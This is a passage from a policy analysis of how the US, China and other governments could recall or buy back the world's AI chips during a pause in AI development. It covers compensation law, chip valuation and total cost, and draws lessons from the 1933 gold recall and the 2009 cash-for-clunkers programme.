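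Banning possession without compensating owners would be harder to defend for AI chips than for bump stocks. Chips have many lawful and useful applications, so a judge might hesitate to treat them as contraband. The ruling in *McCutchen* depended on a statute older than the devices, and the United States has no long-standing ban on owning AI chips. Bump stock owners in Maryland could at first have moved their devices to another state, whereas a pause agreement would presumably forbid sending chips abroad.

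Congress could strengthen its position by announcing now that it may recall any AI chip sold from a certain date onwards. Buyers would then know the risk when they paid, which would weaken any later argument that a recall upset their expectations. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the announcement would cover more than 60% of it after one year and about 85% after two, even if none of the old chips had failed. The announcement might not remove the government's duty to pay, because the Supreme Court has held, in a case about land, that buying property after a restriction takes effect does not automatically defeat a claim.

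The bump-stock cases also suggest using a new statute rather than an agency's reading of an old one. Owners destroyed their devices in 2019, learned in 2024 that the rule banning them was unlawful, and were still in court in 2026. If the same thing happened with chips, the government would have destroyed billions of dollars' worth of hardware without legal authority.

A ban on large training runs would cost the government least, because owners could keep using their chips for everything else. A company that had bought chips only for frontier training would have the best claim to compensation, but it would need to show that the chips were now worth almost nothing for other work. Even then the claim might fail, because the Supreme Court remarked in a 1992 case about beachfront land that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless.

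The inspections MIRI proposes might raise a separate takings claim. In 2021 the Court ruled that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms for part of the year. It said reasonable health and safety inspections were different, so data centre inspections would probably not count as a taking if access was part of a licensing scheme.

Under American law, leaving the chips in working order is therefore the cheapest option, and it would also let owners resume training fastest if a pause ended. Congress faced a similar choice in 1986, when it banned new machine guns but let people keep those they already owned. According to Smith, it did this partly to avoid paying a large amount of compensation. A chip law with the same exemption would let owners keep all the chips they already have.

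### What the US government could do now

The president has no general power to make owners sell AI chips. The nearest statute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which presidents use to direct industry for national defence. It originally let them requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. While the power existed, President Truman's administration thought the Act's procedure for taking over plants was too slow, so in 1952 it seized the country's steel mills without using any statute. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful within two months. A president who took data centres without authority from Congress would probably lose in court too.

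The rest of the Act is about to lapse unless Congress renews it. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that a temporary funding law signed in September runs until 11 December 2026. The law extends the Act for the same period, according to a staff summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill to renew the Act for five years. The bill had no Senate counterpart as of mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

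Two parts of the Act could affect chips while it lasts:

- Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of others and allocate materials. A president might use it to direct newly made chips away from AI developers, which would slow the replacement of any that the government had bought. To control a material's distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, an awkward finding for a government that wants fewer chips. The House bill would also require a declared emergency or disaster, and U.S. Congress documents show that it would limit such control to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days.
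- Title III lets the government make purchases, but their purpose is to expand production. In October 2026, for example, the Trump administration turned to the Act to increase the output of oil refineries, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). Purchases above $50 million to address a shortfall generally need an act of Congress. At the 2025 price of about $30,000, that sum would buy fewer than 1,700 H100s.

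More recently, the government used the Act in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, after federal agents found about 192,000 respirator masks that a dealer had hoarded. The health department ordered the dealer to supply them and promised to pay their pre-pandemic market value. The provision it used covers people who stockpile scarce materials beyond their reasonable needs, or who stockpile them to resell at inflated prices. It might cover a speculator with a warehouse of idle chips, but not a cloud company that uses its chips.

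Another emergency statute, from 1977, lets the president freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. The president can take ownership only if the United States is at war or under attack, and only of property that belongs to those responsible. Export controls can stop chips from leaving the country but do not change who owns them.

A voluntary programme would need less new legislation, but Congress would still have to fund it. The temporary funding law bars agencies from starting activities that had no funding in the previous year, so no agency could start a chip buyback with its existing budget.

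### China and foreign investors

Since 2004, China's constitution has required the state to pay compensation when it takes private property in the public interest. Chinese law does not clearly guarantee the market price for goods, and the courts are unlikely to overrule the central government. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation also allows the authorities to requisition civilian equipment, with compensation. Some of the country's largest data centres belong to state-owned telecommunications companies, and the government could simply instruct those companies to give up their chips.

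China has forced through large transfers of this kind before. Around 2009, the coal province of Shanxi pushed private mine owners to sell to bigger companies, many of them state-owned, and cut the number of mines from about 2,600 to about 1,050. Many owners complained that the price was too low. China could probably compel chip owners to sell faster than the United States could, but smuggled chips would be harder to reach because their holders keep them out of official records.

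Foreign owners may have another route to payment. Many countries have signed investment treaties that let a state expropriate a foreign investor's assets only for a public purpose, without discrimination and in return for their market value. An investor can take a claim to an international tribunal instead of the local courts. The United States and China have no such treaty with each other, but a South Korean investor in an American data centre could use the trade agreement between South Korea and the United States. Tribunals, like American courts, tolerate general regulation more than seizure. In 2016, for example, the tobacco company Philip Morris lost a claim against Uruguay over rules on cigarette packaging. Many treaties also make an exception for national security, which governments would surely invoke for AI chips.

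Governments negotiating a pause could reduce the number of these claims by agreeing that each will pay all owners on its territory at the same rate, whatever their nationality.

### The gold recall of 1933

In 1933 the US government made its whole population sell it gold, a compact and valuable asset. On 5 April, during a banking crisis, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered people and companies to deliver their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates (paper money redeemable in gold) to a bank by 1 May. They received ordinary currency at the official price of $20.67 an ounce. Each person could keep $100 in gold coin, a little under five ounces, and the order exempted collectors' coins and gold for use in industry or art. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed risked a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison.

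At the end of January 1934, Roosevelt raised the official price of gold to $35 an ounce, an increase of 69%. Someone who had obeyed and sold 100 ounces had received $2,067 for gold that the government now valued at $3,500. The Treasury made a paper profit of about $2.8 billion from the revaluation, and the people who had sold got no share of it.

One of them, a holder of gold certificates named Nortz, sued for the difference. The Supreme Court ruled in 1935, by five votes to four, that Nortz had suffered no loss. The government had already banned private trade in gold, so Nortz could not lawfully have sold it for more. Chip owners might reasonably fear the same argument. If the government banned the main use of AI chips and then bought them at market value, the ban would already have lowered the price it had to pay.

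Nobody knows exactly how many people complied. According to official statistics, the public held about $570 million in gold coin at the end of February 1933 and about $290 million in January 1934, which suggests that roughly half came back. Some of the rest had probably left the country or been melted down years earlier. Much of the returned coin came in during March, before the order but after the Federal Reserve announced that it would list people who had withdrawn gold and not returned it.

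Gold in a bank vault was much easier to collect than coins in a house. Frederick Campbell, a New York lawyer, had about 5,000 ounces at Chase National Bank, which refused to release them. Prosecutors charged him with failing to surrender the gold. The case failed because the president, rather than the Treasury secretary, had signed the order, but the government still took the gold. Chips in a commercial data centre would similarly be easier to collect than a few servers in a private building, because another company has a record of them.

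Owners who had hidden their gold gained on paper from the revaluation. To turn that gain into money, they had to break the law again by selling the gold, for instance abroad, or wait until the end of 1974, when private ownership became legal and gold cost more than five times the 1934 price. Hidden chips would not keep their value for 40 years, but their owners could still profit in the first few years if the buyback made chips scarce.

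Roosevelt relied on a 1917 wartime law that Congress had extended to peacetime emergencies a month before the order. Congress withdrew that extension in 1977, so a president who wanted to recall chips in peacetime would need a new statute. To avoid rewarding owners who hold out, the statute could promise early sellers the difference if the government later pays more for the same model.

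## Setting the price and adding up the cost

A government that makes owners sell usually has to pay market value, but AI chips have no single market price. Few used chips are sold publicly, most rental contracts are private, and the rent for one model can double within weeks. Officials would have to choose a valuation method before making any offer, and that choice could change the payment for the same chip by a factor of several.

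### Four ways to value a chip

A price could rest on what the owner paid, what the owner's accounts show, what another buyer would pay now, or what the chip could still earn:

- Original cost = the price on the invoice
- Book value = original cost × (1 − age ÷ accounting life)
- Resale price ≈ today's price for a new chip of the same model × (1 − age ÷ working life)
- Present value of rental income = the chip's share of the total, over each remaining year *t*, of (rent − running costs) ÷ (1 + discount rate)^*t*

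Original cost is the easiest price to prove, but it ignores wear and treats owners unequally. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI counts the price customers pay as the cost, which includes Nvidia's profit. For Google's TPUs, it counts what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. A buyback at original cost could therefore pay Google much less for its TPUs than it pays Microsoft for Nvidia chips with the same computing power.

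Book value depends on how long the owner's accountants expect the chip to last, so two companies with identical chips could receive different amounts. The resale formula approximates the market price when too few used chips are sold to establish one. The last method needs a discount rate, the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and taking risk. At 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today.

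Two Nvidia chips in December 2026 serve as an example. One is an H100 bought three years earlier for $30,000, and the other is a B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, bought a year earlier for $40,000. The B200 price comes from Temple 8's investment blog, *The Architecture of the Future*. New H100s still cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a price guide from the cloud provider Spheron.

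The H100's rental value takes several steps. In mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour on average, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Longer contracts are cheaper per hour. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a study by a company that runs a market for computing power, puts the three-year H100 rate at 68.2% of the one-month rate. Ornn's analysts estimate these long-term rates, and nobody is bound to trade at them. If $2.74 is treated as a one-month rate:

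- The three-year rent is about $1.87 an hour.
- If customers rent the chip for 90% of all hours, it earns $14,730 a year.
- Electricity, space, repairs and staff, at an assumed $0.60 an hour, cost $5,260, which leaves $9,470.
- Three years of that income, discounted at 10%, are worth about $23,600.

The rent covers the server as well as the chip. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* lists a complete eight-chip system at $400,000 or more, which is at least $50,000 per chip, and the type of H100 used in these systems at $35,000 to $40,000. If the chip accounts for 70% of the value, its share is about $16,500.

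The 10% rate falls between the 7% that CoreWeave pays on most of its debt and the 15% to 16% that buyers of its newest bonds want (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*). Across that range, the H100's value varies only from about $15,000 to $17,400, because the chip has few years of earnings left.

For the B200, the current rent matters much more, but estimates of it differ. In early December, Ornn put it at $8.92 an hour and the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62 (Сизов, 2026, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report). The calculation below uses Ornn's ratio for five-year contracts (53.8%) and assumes running costs of $0.90 an hour.

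| Basis | Three-year-old H100 | One-year-old B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Book value, three-year life | $0 | $26,700 |
| Book value, six-year life | $15,000 | $33,300 |
| Estimated resale price, six-year life | $12,500–17,500 | About $33,300 |
| Present value of rental income | $16,500 | $54,000–79,000 |

The methods roughly agree on the H100 if it lasts six years. For the B200, rental income gives a value well above the price of a new chip. Some of that gap may arise because the calculation underestimates running costs, but the gap is also consistent with a shortage, in which buyers cannot get as many chips as they want at the list price. A cloud company would ask for the rental value, and the government would offer the resale price.

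The choice of rental data alone could change the cost of a buyback by billions of dollars. EconoTimes also gives a median advertised H100 rent of $3.53 for the same week in October. Using that figure would raise the H100's value from $16,500 to about $23,900, adding $32 billion across the roughly 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold. A buyback law could avoid this problem by requiring owners to disclose their actual rental contracts.

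### How fast AI chips lose value

Investors have argued about the lifetime of AI chips since 2025, mainly because it affects the reported profits of the hyperscalers. If a company buys $100 billion of chips and spreads the cost evenly over six years, their book value after two years is $67 billion. If it spreads the cost over three years, their book value is $33 billion. A buyback at book value after two years would therefore pay a company using the six-year schedule twice as much for the same chips.

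Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, accuses the big technology companies of stretching these schedules. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*). The research firm Alpine Macro disagreed for three reasons. First, better software can make Nvidia's A100, then five years old, run two to three times as fast as it did at launch. Second, answering users' questions seldom requires the newest chips, and Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. Third, Chinese buyers would take older chips, through the black market if necessary.

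Rents in 2026 have mostly supported Alpine Macro's view. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Many in the industry had expected H100s to become much cheaper to rent once Blackwell chips arrived. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. In early September, Ornn's rate for H100s was $3.28, up 22% in a month, according to the Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026).

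Ornn makes the strongest case that chips stay useful for many years. On one open model that uses only a small part of its network for each word, a million output tokens (pieces of words) cost $0.12 to produce on an A100 and $0.27 on an H100. The measurements come from different test setups, so the comparison is rough. Customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer in September 2026, up from 74% in March, even though more were available. Ornn's five-year rate for the A100 is 80% of its one-month rate, even though the design would be more than eleven years old when the contract ended.

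But Ornn's own estimates also show newer chips losing value quickly. They imply that in the fourth and fifth years of a contract, a B200 will rent for only 31% of today's one-month rate, and an H100 for 47%. This is probably because today's B200 rents include a large scarcity premium, which will shrink as production catches up with demand.

Other evidence suggests the premium may not last. While rents rose in 2026, the prices AI companies charge per token fell sharply because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) adds that growth in customers' total spending on AI has slowed, most of all among the heaviest users. Developers cannot keep paying more for chips while earning less from each token indefinitely. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* (The Information) reports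 that some AI start-ups are already trying to rent out spare servers.

Most of these sources have something to gain. Burry bets against shares, Ornn runs a market in computing power, and SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals. Still, the rents show that a three-year life is too short, since three-year-old H100s are earning good money. The rents are weaker evidence of what old chips would earn without a shortage. An old chip uses more electricity than a new one for the same work, so it is usually the first to become unprofitable when rents fall.

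### How a pause would change the price

A ban on large training runs would lower chip rents, because developers would need fewer chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Google's AI laboratory used slightly under half of Google's chips. These developers also use many chips to serve customers, which the ban would allow, so the ban might free between a tenth and a third of the world's AI computing power.

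Stopping production of new chips would push rents up, because the stock would no longer grow and everyone with permitted work would compete for the chips already installed.

Something similar happened on a small scale in early 2026. Memory chips became much more expensive, server makers raised their prices by even more, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. According to SemiAnalysis, one-year H100 rents passed $2 an hour in late January and rose another 15% to 20% within a month. Demand was also growing quickly, so the delayed and abandoned data centres explain only part of the increase.

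New American restrictions on Chinese users in November 2026 led to a slight, one-time fall in short-term rents, according to Ornn. The head of a small cloud company estimated that the restrictions might return about one gigawatt of computing capacity to the market. A training ban would be a much larger change, since all the world's AI chips already needed more than 10 gigawatts in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Rents can fall much further for individual owners. SpaceX cut the rent it charged for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour as Anthropic handed chips back, according to Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*.

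To see how this would affect a buyback, suppose that a training ban cut average rents by 30% and a production stop raised them by 60%. Together they would raise rents by 12%. The table applies these illustrative percentages to the three-year-old H100. The middle row assumes that buyers on the day of the announcement think the policy has an even chance of taking effect.

| Valuation date | Training ban only | Production stop only | Both |
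|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone expects the policy | $16,500 | $16,500 | $16,500 |
| At the announcement | $12,700 | $24,200 | $18,000 |
| After the policy takes effect | $8,800 | $31,900 | $19,600 |

The chip's value changes by a larger percentage than its rent because running costs stay the same. A 30% cut in rent removes almost half the value. If the value of every chip in the world changed in the same proportion, a buyback costing $760 billion at the earliest date could cost about $400 billion after a training ban or $1.5 trillion after a production stop.

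A government could be tempted to ban training first and then buy the chips at the lower price that results. Using the earliest date to set the price would protect owners from this, and would protect taxpayers from paying for scarcity that the government had created. American law has some precedent for ignoring price changes that the government causes. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the government need not pay for an increase in the price of tugboats caused by its own wartime buying. When federal agencies buy land for a project, their appraisers disregard any rise or fall in value that the project has caused.

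However, an early pricing date works poorly for voluntary sales. After a production stop, an owner who could earn $31,900 from an H100 would refuse $16,500. The government would have to pay the new price, compel the sale, or finish buying before the stop took effect.

The earliest date is also hard to identify. Pause proposals are public, so traders may already be pricing them in. If traders saw a 20% chance of a training ban alone, the H100 would be worth about $15,000 before any government announced anything.

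Using a single day's price would be a bad choice in any case. Tunguz, a venture investor, noted that the B200's hourly rent rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks in spring 2026. By the method and ratios above, the chip's value would have risen from about $5,000 to $35,000. That exaggerates the change, because long-term rates usually move less than short-term ones, and companies that had just paid $40,000 for a B200 clearly expected it to earn more than $2.31 an hour. An average over the year before the first official proposal would be much harder to distort.

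### Adding up the bill

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what an AI chip buyback would cost, so the totals here are new calculations from published counts and prices.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. Epoch AI's January 2026 count was 15 million H100-equivalents. As a rough check, the whole stock would have cost about $470 billion at that price.

Both numbers are out of date. The stock has grown to roughly 48 million H100-equivalents, which would cost $1.5 trillion at $31,250 each. That estimate is too high because most of the stock is newer chips, which cost less per unit of computing. A B200 costs $40,000, about a third more than an H100 did, but counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, partly because it has two large pieces of silicon in one package. That works out to about $15,800 per H100-equivalent, half the old figure.

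Splitting the stock by generation takes some guesswork. The TPU estimate starts from almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Broadcom's quarterly shipments then doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 2 million, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. If sales in the other quarters were similar, the total is now around 9.5 million. AMD, Amazon and Huawei made about 13% of the computing power sold in late 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and the estimate assumes they have kept that share. The rest is mostly Blackwell chips.

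| Chips | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, H200 and older | 4.8 million | $16,500 | $79 billion |
| Nvidia Blackwell and newer | 27.7 million | $15,800 | $438 billion |
| Google TPUs | 9.5 million | $15,800 | $150 billion |
| AMD, Amazon, Huawei | 6 million | $15,800 | $95 billion |
| Total | 48 million | | About $760 billion |

The table values TPUs and other makers' chips at Blackwell's price per unit of computing, so that owners of equally powerful chips receive the same amount. It prices Blackwell chips as new because most are less than a year old. Industry spending provides a partial check on these prices. The stock has grown by about 28 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would cost $440 billion at these prices. Four hyperscalers planned to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year, according to Parameter, an investment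 site. The two figures are compatible because the larger one also covers buildings and networks.

Owners of new chips would argue for more than $15,800, saying that raw computing power understates how useful their chips are. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The next table varies both the count and the price. The low price is the B200's book value assuming a three-year life, and the high price is its rental value at SemiAnalysis's December rate. Both prices are divided by 2.53 and rounded. Small owners are all owners except the five hyperscalers, China's companies, xAI and CoreWeave.

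| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stock, H100-equivalents | 32 million | 48 million | 72 million |
| Price per H100-equivalent | $10,000 | $15,800 | $21,000 |
| Cost of the whole stock | $320 billion | $760 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Small owners, H100-equivalents | 5 million | 9 million | 14 million |
| Cost of small owners' chips | $50 billion | $140 billion | $290 billion |

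Using Ornn's higher December rent would raise the high case above $2.2 trillion. Paying small owners a 50% mark-up, along the lines of Krueger's proposal, would add about $70 billion to the middle case.

If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will gain about 4 million H100-equivalents a month, and each month of delay will add around $60 billion to the cost of a buyback. Cheaper computing would offset some of that increase, but the price per unit of computing has roughly halved over a generation of chips, while the stock has multiplied.

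### What the chip price leaves out

A data centre without its chips still has servers, cooling, networks and power lines, most of which its owner bought for AI. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the site Amazon built in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, more than three times the chip price above. At the same rate, the world's AI data centres would have cost $2.4 trillion. The rate is probably too high for newer sites, and an owner could find other uses for an empty building with a gigawatt of power. But specialised cooling and networking equipment would lose much of its value, and the owner might have years left on contracts to buy electricity.

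Many owners have also borrowed against their chips. Suppose a company borrowed $35,000 against a B200 and repaid $7,000 in the first year. If the government then paid $26,700, the chip's book value assuming a three-year life, the lender would take all of it. The company would still owe $1,300 and would have lost the chip that earned the money for repayments. A fair scheme would need a rule on whether lenders share that loss.

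According to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan*, most banks still understand little about AI data centres and want a financially strong customer or guarantor, often a hyperscaler, behind each GPU loan. Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees for its cloud customers, according to *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. If a buyback left cloud companies unable to pay, some of the losses would fall on Nvidia and the hyperscalers, including hyperscalers that had already sold their own chips.

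A buyback would also affect cloud companies' customers. SemiAnalysis reports that AI developers sign four- and five-year contracts for clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 of the newest chips, and increasingly pay more than 20% in advance. At the five-year B200 rate calculated above, about $3.56 an hour, a contract for 24,000 chips is worth $3.7 billion, and a 20% advance is about $750 million. The developer would want that money back from a cloud company that no longer had chips to rent. US law might not make the government pay for the lost contract, so Congress would have to decide whether to cover it. Some customers would be glad to end their contracts, since start-ups with too many servers are already looking for someone to take over their leases.

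Shareholders in the chip industry could lose the most. A buyback would pay chip owners but not Nvidia, which has already sold the chips, or the factories and equipment makers that would lose future orders. In October 2025, Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion, more than six times the middle estimate for all the world's AI chips combined.

### Whether governments could afford it

Buying the whole stock for $760 billion would cost slightly more than the four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. The industry has struggled to fund even one year of spending at that level from its own income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A production stop would end much of that spending, and the savings could offset some of the companies' losses from a low buyback price.

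The US government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year and borrowed about $1.8 trillion of it. Buying every AI chip in the world would take about 11% of a year's spending. If each country paid for the chips on its own territory, the American bill would be about $550 billion, or 8% of a year's federal spending, and China's would be about $76 billion. Congress has approved more in an emergency. The first big pandemic relief law, passed in March 2020, cost about $2.2 trillion. The government might later recover some of the cost of a buyback by reselling chips for permitted work.

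The reader who proposed dismantling the chip supply chain estimated, after revision, that Plan A would cause 30% to 50% of the market losses that dismantling would. But this ratio does not show whether either loss is bearable. If dismantling wiped out a $5 trillion Nvidia, the revised estimate implies that Nvidia would still lose $1.5 trillion to $2.5 trillion in value under Plan A.

The government could afford to pay for the hardware alone. Covering shareholders' losses as well would be much harder, because compensating Nvidia's shareholders would take most of a year's federal budget, before counting shareholders in the companies that make its chips and the machines that print them. Governments rarely compensate investors for profits they expected but did not get, so an actual programme would probably pay for the chips and leave shareholders with the rest of the loss. Pension funds hold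 many of those shares, and a crash in share prices would also reduce tax revenue just as the government was borrowing to pay for the chips.

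## Writing rules so that the money removes chips: cash for clunkers

A government could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a buyback and still remove little computing power. Owners might hand in chips they were about to scrap, claim twice for the same chip, or spend the money on newer chips. The United States faced similar problems in 2009 with "cash for clunkers" (officially the Car Allowance Rebate System), a scheme for replacing cars that used a lot of fuel. It paid for about 680,000 cars in a few weeks, and economists have studied how much difference the money made.

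### Which cars qualified

Congress passed the programme in June 2009, during a deep recession, to revive car sales and put more efficient vehicles on the road. It gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, 30 days to write the detailed rules. NHTSA's *Consumer Assistance to Recycle and Save Act of 2009* (2009), the agency's report to Congress, lists the main conditions for the old car:

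- It could be driven.
- Its registration and insurance had run without a break for the past year.
- It was less than 25 years old.
- Its official fuel economy was 18 miles per gallon or less (the largest work trucks, which have no official rating, had a separate rule).

The owner also had to buy or lease a new vehicle with a list price of $45,000 or less. A new passenger car had to get at least 22 miles per gallon. The buyer received $3,500 if the car got 4 to 9 more miles per gallon than the old vehicle, and $4,500 if it got at least 10 more. The required improvements were smaller for trucks. Each person could use the programme only once.

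These conditions blocked some abuses. Nobody could tow in a wreck and collect $4,500 for it. Requiring a year of registration and insurance made it hard to buy a cheap old car just to trade it in, and it kept out cars that had been sitting unused, whose removal would have saved no fuel.

### Making sure the old cars stayed off the road

Before writing its rules, NHTSA spoke to officials in Germany, Texas and California who had run similar schemes. These conversations made the agency very concerned that people would resell the old cars instead of scrapping them.

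Germany's scheme ran from January to September 2009. It paid €2,500 to people who scrapped a car at least nine years old and bought a replacement, and its €5 billion budget was enough for 2 million cars. Owners proved the scrapping with a certificate from a scrapyard, but nobody had to destroy the engine first. In August 2009 a German detectives' association estimated that criminals had exported up to 50,000 of the cars (about 2.5% of the total), many of them to Africa and eastern Europe.

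NHTSA made American dealers destroy the engine themselves. A mechanic drained the oil, poured in sodium silicate solution, and ran the engine briefly. The heat evaporated the water and left a glassy solid that jammed the moving parts. The dealer also marked the ownership document "Junk Automobile, CARS.gov" to discourage anyone from registering the car again.

The dealer then passed the car to an approved disposal facility, which had 180 days to crush or shred it. NHTSA later extended this to 270 days. The facility reported the vehicle identification number to a national database when the car arrived and again after destroying it. It could sell some parts but not the engine, which was a significant loss for the salvage trade. Trade representatives put the engine and drive train at 60% to 65% of a salvaged car's value, according to *Auto Industry* (2010), a review by the Government Accountability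 Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes.

Officials found little fraud. The transport department's inspector general received about 4,200 contacts about the programme through a complaints hotline, and only 23 involved possible fraud. Most of these were allegations that someone was reselling old cars or accepting ones that did not run. By December 2009 dealers had refunded $3.4 million, about 0.1% of the money paid out. But NHTSA was still waiting for a full database of the disposal facilities' certificates, so it could not yet have detected every resale.

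### The backlog in paying dealers

The dealer gave the customer the credit as an upfront discount, then claimed the money from NHTSA. Each claim had to include the ownership document, proof of insurance and registration, the sales contract, and signed statements from the dealer and the customer. To keep out fake dealers, NHTSA asked car makers to identify real dealers and sent each a registration code.

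NHTSA expected no more than 250,000 claims, spread fairly evenly over several months. Dealers entered more than 100,000 in the first seven days. The initial $1 billion was almost gone within two weeks, and Congress added another $2 billion on 7 August. The computer system repeatedly slowed down or failed. Reviewers rejected more than 90% of the early claims for missing documents, some of them by mistake. When NHTSA closed the system on 25 August, it had received about 690,000 claims and was still reviewing 615,000 of them.

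The agency and its contractors eventually put more than 7,000 people to work on the backlog. They did about two million reviews, since dealers submitted most claims more than once and two people had to approve each payment. By December NHTSA had paid 677,842 claims worth $2.85 billion, an average of $4,209 each. Congress had wanted dealers paid within 10 days, but they waited an average of 17 days after filing a complete claim, or 30 days after their first attempt.

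An average dealer made about 36 claims, so small businesses were lending the government roughly $150,000 each. Some dealers made customers sign agreements to repay the credit if NHTSA rejected the claim. Under the original rule, dealers also had to destroy the engine before they applied, so a rejected claim could leave them with neither the money nor a car they could sell. In early August NHTSA let them delay destroying the engine until the seventh day after payment. This protected dealers, but the government was now paying for cars that still ran.

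NHTSA also had trouble working out when to end the program. It learned of a sale only when the dealer entered the claim, after the customer had received the discount. The agency had to hire a contractor to survey dealers and estimate when the money would run out.

### How many sales the programme caused

Part of the money went to people who would have bought a new car anyway. To find out how many, NHTSA had dealers give each buyer a short questionnaire asking whether they would have traded in the old car that month without the credit. From the answers, it estimated that the programme caused 88% of the sales. GAO questioned this figure's reliability because NHTSA, short of time, had skipped some standard steps in designing and running the survey.

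Later studies used comparison groups instead of asking buyers. *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus* (Mian and Sufi, 2010) counted the eligible old cars in 957 US cities before the programme and compared new-car purchases in cities that had many with purchases in cities that had few. Purchases rose much more in the cities with many eligible cars during July and August 2009, which implied about 360,000 extra sales nationwide. Afterwards, purchases were lower in those cities than in the others. By the end of March 2010, the difference in total purchases since July 2009 had almost disappeared, because most of the extra buyers had bought only a few months early.

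The published version of *The effects of fiscal stimulus* puts the increase at 370,000 and finds that lower sales over the next ten months offset most of it. To test whether chance could explain the pattern, Mian and Sufi repeated the comparison as if the program had started in various earlier months. None of these start dates produced as large a rise or as sharp a fall. Their method would miss any effect that raised sales equally in every city, for example by making people more confident about the economy.

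In *Evaluating "Cash-for-Clunkers"*, Li, Linn and Spiller (2013) used Canada as the comparison group and also found about 370,000 extra sales. They calculated that about 45% of the money therefore went to people who would have bought a new vehicle anyway. Canada is an imperfect comparison because it had its own scrappage scheme, but most participants there received only C$300 or a small benefit such as a public transport voucher.

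*Cash for Corollas* (Hoekstra, Puller and West, 2014) compared households whose old car's fuel economy fell just inside the program's limit with households whose car fell just outside it. The two groups should be much alike, except that only the first could get the credit. On this comparison, nearly 60% of the money went to households that would have bought a car during the same two months anyway. The rest bought no more than eight months early.

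The fuel-economy rules also led buyers to choose cheaper cars. Hoekstra and colleagues first estimated the average price difference at $5,000 and later revised it to $7,600. They concluded that the $3 billion programme, which was meant partly to help car makers, had reduced total spending on new vehicles by $5 billion.

| Estimate | Basis | Extra sales in the short run | Public cost per extra sale |
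|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Survey of buyers | 598,000 | $4,800 |
| Maritz, a research firm | Survey of buyers | 542,000 | $5,300 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Normal rate of trade-ins | 440,000 | $6,500 |
| Mian and Sufi | Comparison of cities | 370,000 | $7,700 |
| Li and colleagues | Comparison with Canada | 370,000 | $7,700 |
| Hoekstra and colleagues | Comparison at the fuel-economy limit | About 270,000 | $10,500 |
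| Edmunds, a car website | Sales of vehicles outside the programme | 125,000 | $22,800 |

Each cost is $2.85 billion divided by the corresponding estimate. The Edmunds figure is so low partly because it accounts for expected sales up to August 2010 and so subtracts some purchases that buyers had only brought forward. The two highest estimates come from surveys of buyers. A chip seller would have a stronger reason than a car buyer to tell officials that the payment changed its plans, so a government should not rely on sellers' answers.

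### Cars near the end of their lives

These studies measure new car sales, but an evaluation of a chip buyback would need to measure how many old chips it removed from use. If a driver who had already decided to buy a new car traded in a working pickup, the credit produced no extra sale, but it scrapped a pickup that another driver might have used for years. How much removal a buyback causes depends on how much longer each item would otherwise have stayed in use.

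In NHTSA's survey, most buyers who said the programme had changed their timing would have disposed of the old car within two years. Some of those cars would have gone to the scrapyard anyway, but others would have gone to new owners, and in those cases the programme may have removed more than two years of driving.

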